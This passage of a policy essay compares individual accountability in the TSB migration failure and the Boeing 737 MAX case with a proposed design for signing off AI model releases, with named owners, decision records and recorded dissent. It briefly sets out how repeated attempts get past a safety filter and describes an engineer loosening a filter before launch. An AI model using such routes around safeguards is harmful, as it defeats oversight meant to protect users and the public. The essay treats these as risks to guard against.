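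In the weeks before the move, the PRA, one of TSB's regulators, told the bank more than once that it was worried about how much essential work was unfinished. It asked for a clear account of the risks TSB was accepting, but left the decision to the bank.

### Why the regulators fined only Abarca

In December 2022 TSB paid fines of £29.75 million to the FCA and £18.9 million to the Bank of England's PRA. It also paid about £366 million for compensation and repairs, and its chief executive lost his job over the failure, according to Finextra's *TSB fined £48.6 million over operational resilience failures*. In April 2023 the PRA fined Abarca £81,620. He is the only individual either regulator publicly fined over the migration.

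The PRA explained why it fined Abarca but not why it fined nobody else. The paperwork is probably part of the reason. Abarca's statement of responsibilities covered the bank's technology, and he was specifically responsible for the relationship with SABIS. TSB had broken a rule on supervising suppliers, and he had signed a paragraph about SABIS. The regulator could therefore connect the rule to a specific duty, person and date. Directors and other executives had a better defence because they could say it was reasonable to rely on the signed word of the colleague in charge.

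A more damaging decision left no such trail. TSB had planned to test its two new data centres together under heavy use. This would have taken cash machines out of service for three or four hours, so TSB accepted a proposal from SABIS to test only one, on the assumption that both were set up the same way. After the move, errors in how the two centres worked together cut off many customers' sessions. The planned test might have caught some of these errors.

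Nobody documented the decision to test one data centre or took it to the committee that should have made it. The 65-page test report mentioned the decision, but the two-page summary that executives received at 17:19 on the evening before the board met did not flag it. Paul Pester, the chief executive at the time, said the decision had been kept from him and the board (BBC News, *TSB lacked common sense before IT meltdown, says report*). The decision came from Abarca's department, but the PRA's findings against him do not include it.

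It would be unfair to call Abarca a scapegoat, though. He had the authority to object and had used it in 2017, when he played a key part in postponing the move. Williams (2019) reported that Slaughter and May found he had failed to alert the bank's management to problems and had made an "ill-judged" assessment that the bank was ready. It is fairer to complain that his signature made him easy to identify, while there was no signature to identify whoever agreed to the reduced test.

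The fine was also small, at roughly five and a half weeks' pay. The PRA started from 15% of his yearly income of about £777,000, then reduced the fine by 30% because he settled. It found no dishonesty or recklessness.

### Ten years of the regime

The case against Abarca was the first for breaking the Senior Manager Conduct Rules, according to Doyle Clayton's *PRA fines the former Chief Information Officer of TSB Bank* (2023). The regime was seven years old by then. Regulators had used its general conduct rules against a bank's chief executive once before, in 2018, when they fined Jes Staley of Barclays about £642,000 for trying to unmask a whistleblower.

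Such a low count could mean that managers had become more careful or that regulators rarely pursued them. It is hard to tell which, because the regime began for all banks on the same day and left no comparison group. In the PRA's December 2020 evaluation, about 95% of surveyed firms thought the regime was improving individual behaviour. But these firms were answering their own regulator, and their opinions are weaker evidence than a fall in misconduct would be.

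The government has since decided that the regime costs too much. It began a review with the two regulators in December 2022, and they finished the first set of changes in April 2026 (Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA and PRA finalise rules on SM&CR Phase 1 reforms* (2026)). They all aim to halve the regulatory burden while keeping individual accountability robust (HFW's *Key update on SM&CR reforms* (2026)). The changes listed in the FCA's *PS26/6* (2026) include some to statements of responsibilities and responsibilities maps. Shorter forms need not do harm, but saving effort on these two documents is risky because they connected Abarca to SABIS.

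HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime Consultation Response* (2026) accompanied the April changes. A second phase needs an Act of Parliament. Under the Certification Regime, banks check each year that certain less senior staff are fit for their jobs. According to Forvis Mazars' *PS26/6* (2026), the plan includes taking this regime out of primary legislation. This change would let the regulators replace the yearly check with something lighter.

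### When a bank uses AI

In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the FCA to explain by the end of the year who in a firm should be accountable for harm caused through AI (The Independent's *UK financial system ‘may not be prepared enough for major AI-related incidents’*). The committee thought regulators were waiting to see what happened. The Bank of England rejected that description, and the FCA argued that such a fast-changing technology needed something other than traditional rules and guidance, according to Computer Weekly's *Finance regulators to address AI risks*. The FCA did agree to publish examples.

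Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, told the committee on 13 October that the FCA was not yet seeking new powers over AI (The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026)). Six days later, the FCA published examples of good and poor practice, with 20 short case studies (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026)). It expects senior managers to be personally accountable for AI systems (The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026)). National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026) adds that they should take reasonable steps to understand and reduce AI risks in their areas, and seek expertise where needed.

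The FCA also found that some firms had started using AI tools before deciding who was in charge of them, so staff had no clear way to escalate a concern. Others had no formal process for testing and approving uses of AI, which left gaps in their records. A firm should now be able to explain who oversees a model day to day and who is ultimately accountable for using it (Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026)).

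This answers only part of the committee's question. A British bank that builds its fraud checks on a model from OpenAI or Anthropic must have a manager who answers for that use, and the PRA's reasoning in Abarca's case suggests that the manager can't pass the duty on to the supplier. But the regime does not cover the person in California who approved the model's release. The bank's manager must take reasonable steps to oversee a product but mostly can't see its test results, its safeguards or who approved it. AI suppliers would be a harder case than SABIS, which belonged to the same group as TSB.

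### One pilot and the 737 MAX

American aviation shows what can happen when authorities look for a responsible individual only after an accident. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Each time, software called MCAS acted on a false reading from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new aircraft, but it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. Boeing pays its employees who do this work, and its managers decide their careers. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents reported feeling undue pressure, according to the House of Representatives transport committee's final report in 2020. An engineer who signs for the regulator while working for the manufacturer has a duty to refuse to sign if a design does not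 comply, but may suffer professionally for refusing.

Prosecutors charged only one person, Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX. His job included dealing with the FAA group that decided how much training pilots would need, but he did not design or certify MCAS. The FAA group agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Boeing's engineers had meanwhile extended MCAS to act at low speeds too. In November 2016 Forkner noticed this behaviour in a simulator and wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)".

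Prosecutors alleged that he then concealed what he had learned. His lawyers replied that the engineers had not told him about the change and that the government was making him a scapegoat. A judge dismissed two of the six charges, and in March 2022 a Texas jury acquitted him of the other four, all for wire fraud, in less than two hours. The government failed to prove a crime, but the verdict did not settle who should have made sure that the FAA knew.

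Boeing agreed in 2021 to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge. In that agreement, the Justice Department attributed the deception to two technical pilots and stated that senior management had not facilitated it. Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive during both crashes, later paid $1 million to settle civil claims that he had misled investors about the aircraft's safety after the first crash. Nobody at Boeing has had to answer individually for the decision to let MCAS depend on one sensor.

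The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this kind of outcome a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argued that a person can similarly protect the reputation of a complex automated system and its makers, by taking the blame for a failure over which that person had little control. Her examples include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of Air France Flight 447, who had to take over suddenly when automation failed.

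The pilots of the two 737 MAX aircraft fit her idea most closely, because early commentary focused on whether they had followed the right procedure. Forkner fits it less closely. He was closest to the regulator rather than the controls, and he had some control over what the FAA heard, but none over the sensor, the engineers or the schedule. At an AI developer, the on-call responder who advises that a test can continue is in a similar position, and so is the evaluator who reports a score just below the threshold.

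Abarca and Forkner could both be identified from what they had written. TSB had given Abarca the duty, the information and the authority to refuse before he signed, whereas prosecutors chose Forkner after the fact. Congress has since tried to protect the manufacturer's employees who act for the FAA. A 2020 law gave the agency a say in who they are and allowed penalties for managers at the manufacturer who interfere with them.

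### A release with six owners

Several proposals for AI developers borrow from these older industries. Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, has suggested that developers adopt the three lines of defence. He argued in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023) for a team that checks the company's risk management and reports directly to the board. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) explained how to write a safety case, a structured argument that a model is acceptably safe. A developer might argue that the model is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that controls outside the model would prevent one, or that the model is trustworthy even though it could cause one.

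TSB had all three lines of defence and 972 pages of argument, and still went live too early. A design for AI developers therefore has to specify who is responsible for each act and who can refuse it, as well as which teams and documents exist.

A hypothetical developer wants to release a coding model in March. Its rules require stronger safeguards for any model that solves at least 20 of 40 hacking tasks, and this one solves 23. Six people are each responsible for one action.

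| Act | Owner | Limit on the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Set the threshold | Head of risk standards | Must review it every six months, and the board approves changes |
| Run the tests | Head of evaluations | Cannot change the threshold, and internal auditors repeat a sample |
| Judge the result | Chief safety officer | Only the board can dismiss this person, whose bonus does not depend on launches |
| Accept the residual risk | Chief executive | Cannot accept it unless the safety officer finds the safeguards adequate |
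| Approve the release | Head of product | Must confirm that nothing has changed since the judgement |
| Order withdrawal | Head of incident response | Can act alone, but restoring the model takes a new decision |

This divides work that Anthropic's policy largely gives to one officer. It also separates accepting the risk from approving the release, which usually go together. The chief executive decides whether the remaining risk is tolerable, and the head of product, who probably wants the release most, has to vouch that the company is releasing what it tested.

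Suppose the evaluators send 1,000 harmful requests to the model and its filter lets 12 (1.2%) through. One evaluator objects that real attackers try again. If each attempt had an independent 1.2% chance, an attacker who made 50 attempts would succeed at least once about 45% of the time (1 − 0.988⁵⁰). The safety officer agrees and adds a condition that the company suspend any account after five blocked requests. That cuts the chance to about 6% per account. An attacker with a dozen accounts would still have roughly an even chance, so the chief executive has to accept that risk in writing or ask for more safeguards.

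Two days before the launch, an engineer loosens the filter, as in the earlier example where nobody checked the change. This time the head of product cannot truthfully confirm that nothing has changed, so the model goes back to the evaluators, who find that 31 requests now get through. The safety officer withdraws the finding, the engineer restores the old filter, and the launch slips by three days. A dishonest or badly informed head of product could still sign, so software should automatically compare the version being released with the version the evaluators tested.

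#### What goes into the decision record

The record should fit on about two pages, with the evidence attached. Each owner writes their part in their own words and states what they did not check. Identical attestations would then at least look suspicious.

| Entry | Content in this case |
|---|---|
| Decision | Release to business customers on 5 March |
| Rule | Threshold of 20 tasks, last reviewed in January |
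| Evidence | 23 of 40 tasks solved; 12 of 1,000 harmful requests got past the filter |
| Judgement | Safeguards adequate if the company suspends accounts after five blocked requests |
| Risk accepted | An attacker with many accounts may get through |
| Dissent | One evaluator wanted a full test with repeated attempts first |
| Vetoes | Everyone who could have refused that day, and what each had received |
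| Grounds for withdrawal | Evidence that the model helped in a serious break-in, or a new way around the filter |

Dissenters write their own entries, and nobody else may edit them. The decision's owner must reply in writing before the release. In this case the safety officer might answer that account suspension deals with most of the problem and that a full test will follow within a month. If the evaluator turns out to be right, an investigator can see that the company knew of the objection and can judge whether the reply was reasonable.

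Small technical choices need an entry as well, because TSB's staff did not think that testing only one data centre was a risk. A simple rule would be to record every departure from the test plan, whether or not anyone considers it dangerous.

#### Absences

Each owner has a deputy, appointed in advance, who receives the same papers and takes on the same duty. Nobody can stand in for a person whose work they check, so the head of product cannot deputise for the safety officer. If the safety officer and the deputy are both away, the release waits. But somebody with the power to order a withdrawal must be on duty at all times, and if nobody answers within 30 minutes, any of the other five owners can order it.

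British banks have a similar arrangement called the 12-week rule, which has let a firm cover a senior manager's unexpected absence for a limited time without prior approval. The regulators included the rule in the April 2026 reforms.

#### Who sees the names

Customers and journalists should be able to look up the names and posts of the six owners, as they can for a bank's senior managers on the FCA's public register. A regulator should receive the names of the deputies and the full record, including the dissent.

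The names of testers, dissenters and on-call staff would stay sealed. On the day of the release, the company would give an outside custodian a dated copy of the record so that nobody could rewrite it later. Investigators could open the sealed part after an incident that met criteria set in advance, such as a death or a break-in at another company. Even then, a public report would refer to these people by role.

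No US regulator has this job for AI models. A developer could still adopt most of the design and lodge its records with an auditor. It would then have named owners and reliable records, but only its board could impose consequences. A state could go further by requiring companies to file the names, as New York already does with its three contacts.

### Scapegoats

The most serious objection to naming people is that a company under pressure will blame whoever is most convenient. It could hire a well-paid, named safety officer to take the blame instead of the chief executive.

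Whether that happens depends on what power the named person has. The safety officer in this design can refuse, has protection from dismissal by the people who want the launch, and is not the person who accepts the risk. The chief executive signs separately. A regulator should then apply the British test and ask whether each owner did what was reasonable with the information they had, which would excuse a safety officer deceived by colleagues. People who promptly report an honest mistake should keep the kind of protection pilots have when they report to NASA.

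This won't remove the temptation entirely. TSB's directors escaped fines partly because a more junior colleague had given them a signed assurance. The chief executive's entry should therefore list the parts of the safety officer's evidence that the chief executive read and questioned. Relying on a colleague would still be a defence, but a weaker one for someone who had asked no questions.

### Box-ticking

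Managers who fear a fine may produce paperwork instead of thinking about the risks. For example, after a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that its safety case had become a paperwork exercise based on the assumption that the aircraft was safe, and he criticised individuals by name. The armed forces then introduced duty holders, officers who are each personally responsible for the risk to life in their area and can halt flights.

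They responded to bad paperwork by making particular people responsible, which suggests that naming people need not lead to box-ticking. Signatures become a formality when the signatory has nothing to decide or too much to read. The two-page limit and the requirement that signatories state what they have not checked should help. Auditors could also pick a few statements each year and ask the people who signed them to explain them without notes.

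Some waste is likely to remain. The British government is trying to halve the burden of the regime, which suggests it doesn't think all the forms are useful. An AI developer should probably reserve the full procedure for models that cross a threshold and use a shorter record for minor updates.

### Harassment

People who work on AI safety may receive threats, especially after a disaster or an unpopular refusal to release a model. Executives are mostly public figures, and their companies can afford to protect them. An evaluator who lives in a shared flat has no such protection, and this is the main reason to seal the names of junior staff.

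If one of the six owners faced a credible threat, the regulator could let the company temporarily publish that person's job title instead of their name. The regulator would still know the name, so this would weaken accountability only a little. The company should not be able to grant itself this exemption.

### Indemnities

A fine does little to deter a manager if the employer pays it. FCA rules forbid a firm from paying a penalty the FCA has imposed on an employee, and forbid insurance against such penalties. By contrast, Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, lets a company cover an officer's legal costs and some penalties if the officer acted in good faith.

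It seems fair for an employer to cover legal costs, since few people would take the safety officer's job if one investigation could bankrupt them, but covering the penalty defeats its purpose. Even without an indemnity, £81,620 is not much to someone who could earn millions from a successful launch. An AI executive would probably care more about being banned from similar posts, or losing shares that the company had held back for several years, and an employer can't easily make up for a ban.

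### Decisions that no member owns

In this design, committees advise and individuals decide. This avoids most of the problem raised by the committee that released a model most of its members would have refused, a decision that seems impossible to trace to any one person. If a committee advises the safety officer, by two votes to one, that each safeguard is adequate, the officer still has to judge the safeguards together and sign for the result.

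The method doesn't work for a board, which has to decide collectively. If a board committee has the power to halt a release, its minutes should record each member's view on each condition. Britain makes some directors individually answerable by treating the chairs of a bank's board and its main committees as senior managers, each with their own statement. A chair can answer for whether members had the right papers and enough time, though not for how they voted. TSB's directors could hardly have had either, with 972 pages to read and four attestations missing.
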